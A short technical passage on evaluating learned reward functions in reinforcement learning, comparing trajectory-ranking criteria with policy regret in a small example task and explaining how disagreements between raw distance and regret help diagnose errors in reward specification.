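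Some criteria also use more information about the learned reward than others. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* compares how the true and learned rewards rank a whole set of trajectories, because a test of the trained policy covers only the top-ranked ones. In the small task, this comparison detects the exchanged reward's mistake about Y and W before anything blocks the route to X. But it gives the exchanged and raised rewards the same score, two correct comparisons out of three, although only the raised reward fails in training. Comparing rankings finds more errors, but planning or training is needed to tell which of them matter in a particular environment.

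If an experimenter can compute both kinds of score, a disagreement between them helps locate the problem. A large raw distance with low regret suggests a difference in scale or shaping, which the experimenter can check by removing both and measuring again. If the distance stays large, the reward may have errors that don't show up in this environment, and the experimenter can test for them by removing the best option or changing the dynamics. A small distance with high regret suggests an error in a close comparison, as in the raised reward, or outside the coverage distribution. The experimenter should then look at where the trained policy goes and add those transitions to the comparison.
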